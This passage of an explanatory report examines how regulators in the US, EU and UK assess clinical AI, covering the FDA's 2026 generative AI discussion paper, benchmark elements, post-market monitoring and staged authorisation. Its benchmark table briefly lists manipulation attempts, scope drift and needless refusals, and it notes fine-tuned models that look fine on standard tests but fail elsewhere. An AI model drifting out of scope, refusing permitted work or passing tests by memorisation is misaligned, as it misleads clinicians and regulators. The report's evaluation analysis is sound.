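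Some updates are hard to test. Eye2Gene, another product at the workshop, analyses retinal scans to help identify inherited eye diseases. These diseases are rare, and genetic confirmation can take a long time. If a clinic confirmed one case every two weeks, it would need more than two and a half years to collect the 69 cases that a busier hospital could collect in five weeks. The developers also expect to add genes as scientists discover them, so a fixed test set will gradually stop representing what the product does, but replacing it would make it harder to compare new versions with old ones.

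The third product, DeepX AI's Dermosight, helps pharmacies assess suspicious skin lesions. The UK has too few images of darker skin to train and test it well for everyone. Participants liked the idea of agreeing in advance how the company could retrain the model when more data arrived, but they had not decided whether foreign or artificially generated images would be acceptable evidence.

### When a supplier changes the foundation model

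A company that builds on someone else's foundation model doesn't fully control its own updates. NHS Safe Summarisation depends on the underlying model, the rules that govern how the software uses it, the documents it receives and its settings. Workshop participants thought that small changes to the instructions could fit within a change control plan. They thought switching to another version of the foundation model was riskier and would usually fall outside the plan.

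They had good reason for caution, since Epstein's tests suggested that a newer version isn't always better. It may also respond differently to instructions the developer wrote for the old one. The developer has to repeat the tests of the whole product, including how clinicians use it.

Participants also noted that an underlying model might change in ways the product's developer cannot see. Repeating the original tests helps detect this, because the test data stay the same and any lasting change in the results must come from the system. The developer has to ask each question many times, as in any test of a language model. A contract that fixes the version and requires notice of changes would also help, if the supplier keeps to it.

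If an update goes wrong, the usual remedy is to return to the previous version, but the supplier may have withdrawn it. The hospital could then switch to another tested model or stop using AI for the task. Workshop participants warned that stopping may be unrealistic once staffing and daily routines depend on the system. A hospital that wants to keep this option must ensure that enough staff can still do the work without the system, and pay for that even while the system is working well.

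## How regulators judge whether behaviour is predictable enough

Before anyone has seen a system in ordinary use, regulators have to decide whether a company may sell it. In the United States, according to the think tank Bipartisan Policy Center (2025), a manufacturer must show a reasonable assurance that its device is safe and effective, and riskier devices go through more rigorous testing and review. Regulators don't ask companies to predict what a system will do with every patient.

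Federal regulations define "safe" and "effective" in ways that allow for some failures. A device is safe if its probable benefits outweigh its probable risks when people use it as intended, with adequate instructions and warnings. It is effective if it will produce clinically significant results in a significant portion of its target population.

The intended use therefore determines what the manufacturer has to predict. The pneumonia network, for example, could have met the standard for forecasting deaths among hospital patients but failed it if used to choose which patients to send home.

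Nearly all AI devices reach the American market through the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The two must have the same intended use, and new technology must not raise different questions about safety or effectiveness. Showing equivalence is often much easier than measuring the effect on patients. UpDoc obtained clearance without clinical testing, partly because it resembled an earlier insulin calculator.

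Some software avoids review altogether because Congress excluded certain tools for health professionals from the definition of a device. To qualify, a tool must not analyse images or signals, and the professional must be able to independently review the basis for each recommendation. According to The Legal 500's *What Investors Should Be Asking Before They Fund An AI-Enabled Medtech Company* (2026), the FDA's January 2026 guidance on decision support describes when this exclusion may apply and when the agency may choose not to enforce its rules. The exclusion relies on professionals checking the advice, but the studies of automation bias suggest that they will often accept it without checking.

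### What the US, EU and UK ask for

In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance on what manufacturers of AI devices should submit and how they should manage a device over its lifetime. The draft is more specific than the legal standard but isn't binding. According to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, industry groups objected that the draft focuses on complex devices and doesn't address simpler ones.

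Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, most software that informs diagnosis or treatment needs approval from a notified body, a government-appointed organisation that checks devices. The EU's AI Act classes software that needs this approval as high-risk and adds further duties. The UK has no equivalent of the AI Act. Its device regulations date from 2002 and follow older EU law, and it accepts many devices with EU approval.

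| | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Draft guidance asks where the training and test data came from and how well they represent the intended patients | AI Act requires relevant, sufficiently representative data that suit the setting of use | No AI-specific rule in device law |
| Testing | Evidence scaled to risk, often by comparison with an existing device | Clinical evaluation, plus accuracy and robustness requirements in the AI Act | Clinical evaluation |
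| Transparency | Labeling, and a public summary for most cleared devices | Instructions must state accuracy, known risks and, where appropriate, performance for particular groups | Instructions for use |
| Human oversight | Depends on the intended use | Users must be able to understand the system's limits, override it and stop it | No AI-specific rule in device law |

The AI Act's entries describe future duties. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, had postponed the high-risk requirements to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices. The European Commission proposed in December 2025 to apply the AI Act's requirements to medical devices only through device law, so the duties could change again before they take effect.

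Even when these requirements apply, they can't determine how a model will behave. A developer who pools X-rays from two representative hospitals could satisfy a rule about representative data and still train a network that recognises the hospital instead of the pneumonia. The rule is more useful for making the developer keep records that an assessor could use to find the problem.

The EU's device law requires software to perform repeatably and reliably for its intended purpose. A locked risk score easily meets the repeatability requirement. A language model that words its replies differently each time can meet it only if assessors judge repeatability by the medical content, not the wording.

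### What outsiders can see

A hospital choosing a product usually has to rely on the public summary, because the full application is confidential. These summaries often leave out the clinical performance study, which a buyer would most want to see. Of the AI devices that Ren and colleagues reviewed, 44% had no such study or no information about one. A later count found that 3 of 1,357 cleared AI devices had been tested on patient outcomes, the strongest kind of evidence (*1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*).

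When a device's summary omits information about testing, a hospital can't make its own forecast of how the device will perform. The manufacturer may still have done the testing, and the FDA may have seen the results. With the sensitivity, the specificity and its own disease rate, a hospital could estimate how many alerts would be correct. It would also need to know how many sites took part, which scanners they used and how the model performed in each important subgroup.

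The EU requires a public summary of clinical performance only for implants and devices in the highest risk class. Outsiders may therefore learn less about most clinical AI from regulators in Europe than from those in the United States.

### The FDA's two axes of risk

Existing tests suit products with a limited range of inputs. According to MedTech Dive, the FDA thinks a generative AI device may have too many possible inputs and outputs to test. On 18 August 2026, the FDA published a 30-page discussion paper on what to do instead, with 26 questions for the public. The agency says the paper is not guidance, changes no policy and doesn't address whether it has the legal power to adopt these ideas.

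The FDA proposes to judge a function's risk by how far it directs or takes action, and by how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. The first criterion ranges from giving neutral information, such as a cardiovascular risk score, to recommending a specific action, then acting under a clinician's supervision, and finally acting without supervision.

*FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies obtain clearance, gives some of the FDA's examples of how risk varies. Advice to put hydrocortisone on a poison ivy rash is low risk, while advice on adjusting insulin or on whether chest pain needs emergency care is high risk. Among systems that act on their own, one that prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat is less risky than one that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

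A manufacturer couldn't lower the risk by adding "talk to your doctor" to an instruction. The FDA would also consider how a whole conversation might develop, because a chat that starts with general information can end with specific advice. Sending everyone to the emergency department would count as a failure, as would missing a real emergency.

Neither axis measures how often the function is wrong. A reliable insulin adviser and an unreliable one would occupy the same position, and the FDA would have to use the manufacturer's evidence to tell them apart. The grid only helps the FDA decide how much evidence to ask for. *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), by Covington, a law firm that advises device companies, notes that the FDA hasn't said how much evidence it would ask for at each position, or how the grid relates to the three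 legal risk classes for devices.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business federation whose members include device makers and foundation model companies, supports using the two axes to plan evidence. It doesn't want them to become a new classification system, because existing law already determines a device's class and route to market. It also worries that if a small difference in wording moved a product into a much more demanding category, companies would design products to avoid that category rather than to reduce the danger. The Chamber therefore wants objective criteria and worked examples from several fields of medicine.

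The FDA is considering whether to treat functions for patients as riskier, since patients often can't tell when an answer is wrong. The Chamber also objects to this, arguing that the risk depends on what happens between the output and the treatment, including whether a qualified person reviews the output. A tool that prepares someone for a future appointment is less dangerous than one that tells them to change a dose today. But a planned review lowers the risk only if the reviewers catch errors, so the manufacturer should have to measure how many they catch before claiming a lower risk.

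### Ten elements of benchmarking

The proposed evaluation starts with benchmarking, a large set of tests that involve no patients in care. The company would test the finished product, with its instructions and safeguards, not just the foundation model. That is sensible because the models in Epstein's Australian tests improved a lot once they had the right documents. The table is based on Innolitics' account of the ten elements. The FDA would choose among them according to a device's use and risk.

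| Group | Element | What the tests would look for |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Recognising danger | Slow responses to an emergency, false reassurance, too many or too few referrals |
| Safety | Staying within scope | Success of manipulation attempts, gradual drift into other tasks, needless refusals |
| Safety | Handling uncertainty | False confidence about disputed or outdated information |
| Clinical proficiency | Knowledge | Errors about current guidelines, drug interactions and special groups of patients |
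| Clinical proficiency | Gathering information | Missing follow-up questions, incomplete lists of diagnoses, premature conclusions |
| Clinical proficiency | Calculation | Wrong doses for weight or kidney function, unit errors, acceptance of impossible values |
| Clinical proficiency | Communication | Language that patients can't follow, coercion, encouragement to trust the device too much |
| Generalisability | Consistency | Different advice after repetition, rewording, reordering or a long conversation |
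| Generalisability | Subgroups | Worse performance by demographic group, dialect, accent or literacy |
| Agentic skills | Planning and using tools | Unsafe plans, unnoticed tool errors, irreversible steps without a person's approval |

The last row is for agentic systems, which carry out multi-step tasks or operate other software. The list covers most of the language-model failures researchers have found, including outdated rules and answers that change when a question is reworded. A dangerous product could still pass. The fine-tuned models that Dubiński and colleagues tested behaved well on standard questions but badly on questions that resembled their training data. An assessor would need to know what was in the fine-tuning data to choose which questions to add.

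Public benchmarks can also be contaminated, meaning that the test questions appear in a foundation model's training text. The model may then repeat a memorised answer but fail on a similar patient. The developer often can't rule this out. In a document for its 2024 advisory meeting on generative AI, the FDA noted that developers typically can't know everything in such large training datasets. Innolitics reports that the FDA is open to shared benchmarks, which would let reviewers compare products directly. For the scores to stay meaningful, someone would have to keep the questions secret and replace them regularly.

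Someone also has to grade the answers, and many medical questions have no single correct reply. The FDA suggests comparing the device with a panel of qualified clinicians or with a median clinician. Suppose the median clinician gives unsafe advice in 2% of conversations, and the FDA requires evidence that the device's rate is below 3%. If the device is exactly as safe as that clinician, and the FDA accepts a 5% chance of passing a device with a 3% rate, the number of conversations needed for an 80% chance of passing is about

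n = [(1.645 × √(0.03 × 0.97) + 0.842 × √(0.02 × 0.98)) ÷ (0.03 − 0.02)]² ≈ 1,590

One grader spending ten minutes on each conversation would need about 265 hours, and the manufacturer would need the same number of additional conversations for each subgroup it wanted to test this strictly.

Grading by language model would be much cheaper. According to Innolitics, the FDA's requirement that graders be independent of the manufacturer and the model developer would apply to a language model too, which implies the agency might accept one. Independence isn't enough, however, since the language model Chen and colleagues tried as a grader was much harsher than their clinicians. Innolitics recommends checking the model's grades against human grades on a sample of cases. This check would work best for errors that clinicians agree on.

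### Five ways to confirm the results

Benchmarks can't fully establish how a device will perform with patients, so the second stage is clinical confirmation. The FDA describes five approaches, in order of increasing rigour and exposure of patients:

1. **Retrospective evaluation.** The device answers real questions or processes real records from the past.
2. **Shadow deployment.** This is another name for silent running.
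3. **Standardised patient interactions.** Trained actors play patients and talk to the device.
4. **Clinician adjudication.** Clinicians judge how the device handled real cases.
5. **A prospective study.** Researchers follow what happens when people use the device, sometimes in a randomised trial.

The FDA would not require a prospective study in every case. That makes sense for a tool that summarises notes for a doctor, because graders can compare each summary with the record. It makes less sense for a product that questions patients directly. Graders can't tell from a past conversation how the patient would have answered a different question, and an actor who knows the script may volunteer facts that a real patient would leave out. In Bean and colleagues' study, members of the public did no better with the models than without them. The first two approaches would not have revealed this,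 and tests with actors might have missed it too.

The Chamber asks the FDA for examples of when shadow deployment would be enough. One example could be a system that sorts scans into a reading order, since its output doesn't depend on a conversation and the hospital can later compare the order with the diagnoses. But shadow deployment would show only how well the system ranks scans, and a hospital would need another study to find out whether radiologists reach urgent cases sooner.

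### Accepting more uncertainty before release

In its paper, the FDA asks whether to accept more uncertainty about a device's benefits and risks before release in return for more monitoring afterwards. This may be the paper's most important question. For the monitoring, the agency suggests repeating the benchmarks at intervals, having independent clinicians review samples of real conversations, and watching for drift. It also asks whether other AI systems could do some of this work.

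Innolitics strongly supports the exchange and proposed something similar to the FDA in 2024. It argues that a study before release tests one version on one population, while monitoring can find failures that nobody predicted. It also says the cost of early studies can bankrupt a company before it earns anything. Innolitics sells regulatory services to such companies, but its point about unforeseen failures is correct.

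Suppose a product gives dangerous advice in one conversation out of 1,000. A test of 300 conversations has a 74% chance of finding no dangerous advice. If the product then handles 10,000 conversations a day, about ten of them will include dangerous advice. If clinicians review a random 100 each day and recognise every dangerous reply, they will find the first one after about ten days on average, by which time about 100 people will have received dangerous advice.

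Monitoring would probably find a fault that the earlier test would miss, but patients would bear the risk in the meantime. Accepting that risk is easiest to defend when harm becomes visible quickly and doctors can reverse it. It is much harder to defend for a system that can miss cancer, because the missed cases might not become apparent for a year or more.

The FDA would also need a way to make companies keep their commitments. Before allowing the first sale, it could require a fixed review sample, a maximum error rate and a plan for withdrawing the product. Without such conditions, a manufacturer would have less reason to look hard for faults after release, and hospitals might already depend on the product by the time someone found one.

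An earlier consultation on monitoring suggests that companies may resist these conditions. The FDA received more than 100 comments, MedTech Dive reports. Patients wanted stronger reporting, medical groups said manufacturers should be responsible for it, and device companies wanted the agency to use its existing rules. The American Hospital Association urged the FDA to concentrate on higher-risk devices, according to 24x7. If the FDA relaxed its demands before release and companies avoided new duties afterwards, patients would be worse off at both stages.

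### Should AI be licensed like a doctor?

The FDA based its proposal loosely on how medicine trains and evaluates clinicians. Examiners sample a doctor's knowledge rather than testing every case the doctor might see, supervisors watch the doctor with patients, and a licensing board can later restrict the doctor's practice. The FDA cites several recent papers that take a similar approach, including a framework by Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel (2026) for licensing AI, but it would still treat the products as medical devices.

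Licensing fits general-purpose systems in some ways. It would cover a range of tasks, begin with supervised work and continue after the first approval. It would also allow some mistakes, since doctors don't face a strict limit on errors either, as DHInsights points out.

The comparison with doctors is weakest in what an examiner can infer from a passed exam. A doctor who passes has usually also spent years with patients, and someone who answers hard questions correctly can normally be trusted with easy ones. An examiner can't infer the same about a language model. Its exam scores can stay almost the same while its written medical answers get much worse, as happened with Epifano's fine-tuned models. A faulty model can also repeat the same mistake in every hospital that uses it, whereas a doctor's mistakes affect only that doctor's patients.

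The FDA's benchmark elements deal with part of this problem because they test conversation, consistency and safety as well as knowledge. The Chamber would rather drop the language of competency and have manufacturers show how well a device performs each task in its intended use, where it fails and what reduces the danger. This is the better basis for prediction because an assessor can see what to test from a claim such as "identifies the need for emergency care in adults with chest pain", while "competent in primary care" could suggest that the evidence covers untested tasks. For a product that accepts any question, though, the list of tasks may become very long, and the manufacturer still has to show that the product declines tasks that aren't on it.

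### Existing law, new law and hospital-built models

The FDA received more than 500 comments on its discussion paper, with widely differing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Part of the disagreement is about whether device law can cover these products. *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reported that, after the FDA's 2024 advisory meeting, the industry group AdvaMed said the agency's existing powers before and after release were sufficient. The American College of Radiology said the FDA needed to update its routes to market.

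Keeping the present framework is practical because the legal standard already adapts to the risk and the intended use, companies know the procedures, and the FDA can start at once. Covington sees no sign that the agency plans a separate standard of evidence for generative AI. The main weakness is the 510(k) comparison, since an older device with a fixed menu is a poor guide to a product that holds open-ended conversations, even if both have the same stated purpose.

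The FDA may also develop its policy one product at a time. According to Covington, the agency accepted the first predetermined change control plans in 2020, several years before Congress authorised them. Formal guidance on generative AI could likewise be months or years away. Until then, developers have to infer the rules from individual clearances, and public documents like UpDoc's may not show what persuaded the agency.

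The same disclosure problem affects foundation models. The FDA suggests that their developers could voluntarily file confidential information about training data, known medical failures, safeguards and notice of updates. A device company could then refer to the file with the developer's permission. The file wouldn't authorise the model for any medical use, so the company would still have to test its own product. The FDA acknowledges that model developers have little incentive to take part. Buyers could strengthen that incentive by choosing suppliers that file.

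Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, wants Congress to write separate rules for models that academic medical centres develop and use themselves. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports that he opposes both regulating them as commercial devices and leaving them unregulated. Three experts who spoke to RAPS supported him.

There is a good case for testing a model differently if a hospital uses it only on its own patients, because the hospital doesn't need to show that it works elsewhere. But a model can learn shortcuts even within one hospital, and the people who developed it may be the only ones who assess it. Separate rules should therefore require someone outside the development team to check the model, and wider testing before another hospital adopts it.

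### The UK's 44 recommendations

The UK asked an independent body, the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare (2026), to consider a new framework. Its remit covered devices, clinical practice, accountability and how hospitals govern AI. It gathered evidence through public deliberation, professional and industry meetings and a call for submissions, and published 44 recommendations on 10 September 2026. MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations* (2026), dated 6 October, accepts them all and sets out first steps for each. Acceptance commits the government to act, but doesn't by itself change manufacturers' duties.

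The recommendations include staged authorisation, in which a regulator first permits limited use and allows wider use as evidence accumulates. This is close to the exchange the FDA is considering, but the restricted first stage also limits the harm the product can do while nobody yet knows how it behaves.

Suppose a product harms one patient in 1,000. If the first stage includes 3,000 patients and staff check every case, they would expect to see three harmed patients and have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Releasing the same product to 300,000 patients at once could harm 300. Releasing in stages helps only if staff recognise the harm and the regulator is willing to stop the rollout. A first stage at well-equipped teaching hospitals would also be weak evidence of how the product performs at a small clinic with different patients, so each stage should add new kinds of site as well as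 more patients.

The Commission's wider remit matters because much of what determines a system's behaviour is outside the manufacturer's control. A device regulator can require clear instructions, but the hospital decides how many alerts a doctor has to review and whether the doctor has time to disagree.

### Which predictions the evidence supports

The three regimes require different evidence about a system's average accuracy, its accuracy at a single site or in a single subgroup, its output for an individual patient, and its behaviour on untested kinds of input. The table covers current requirements and the main plans to change them.

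| What someone wants to predict | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | Performance evidence, or equivalence to an earlier device | Clinical evaluation; the AI Act will require stated accuracy | Clinical evaluation |
| Accuracy at one site or in one subgroup | Draft guidance asks for subgroup results | AI Act will require data that suit the setting, and group results where appropriate | Mostly left to hospitals; staged authorisation could add evidence from more sites |
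| Output for one patient | Consistency tests proposed for generative AI | General duty of repeatable, reliable performance | No specific AI requirement |
| Behaviour on untested inputs | Warnings and limits on use; scope tests proposed for generative AI | AI Act will require robustness and human oversight | Warnings and limits on use |

All three support predictions of average accuracy best. Even then, a hospital may learn little from a device's equivalence to an older one if the manufacturer tested the older one poorly. None of the three generally requires a test at every hospital before use, so a hospital that installs Epic's newer sepsis model still has to find out which threshold works for its patients.

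A locked risk score passes a repeatability test if it returns 20% every time for the same patient. Riley and colleagues, who study prediction instability, would also want to know whether a model developed from another sample of patients could have given that patient 60%. Under device law, regulators evaluate the model the company intends to sell and generally don't require the company to report what an equally good alternative would have predicted. A doctor who uses the score to discuss surgery still has reason to ask for that information.

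Evidence is hardest to get for inputs that were not tested, so regulators rely largely on limiting the system's intended use. A written limit can work for a scanner that trained staff operate, but a chatbot's users may never read it and can ask about chest pain even if the label excludes it. The chatbot's manufacturer then has to build the limit into the product and test how often it fails. UpDoc's manufacturer, for example, made the app lock when a patient reports a symptom outside the protocol.
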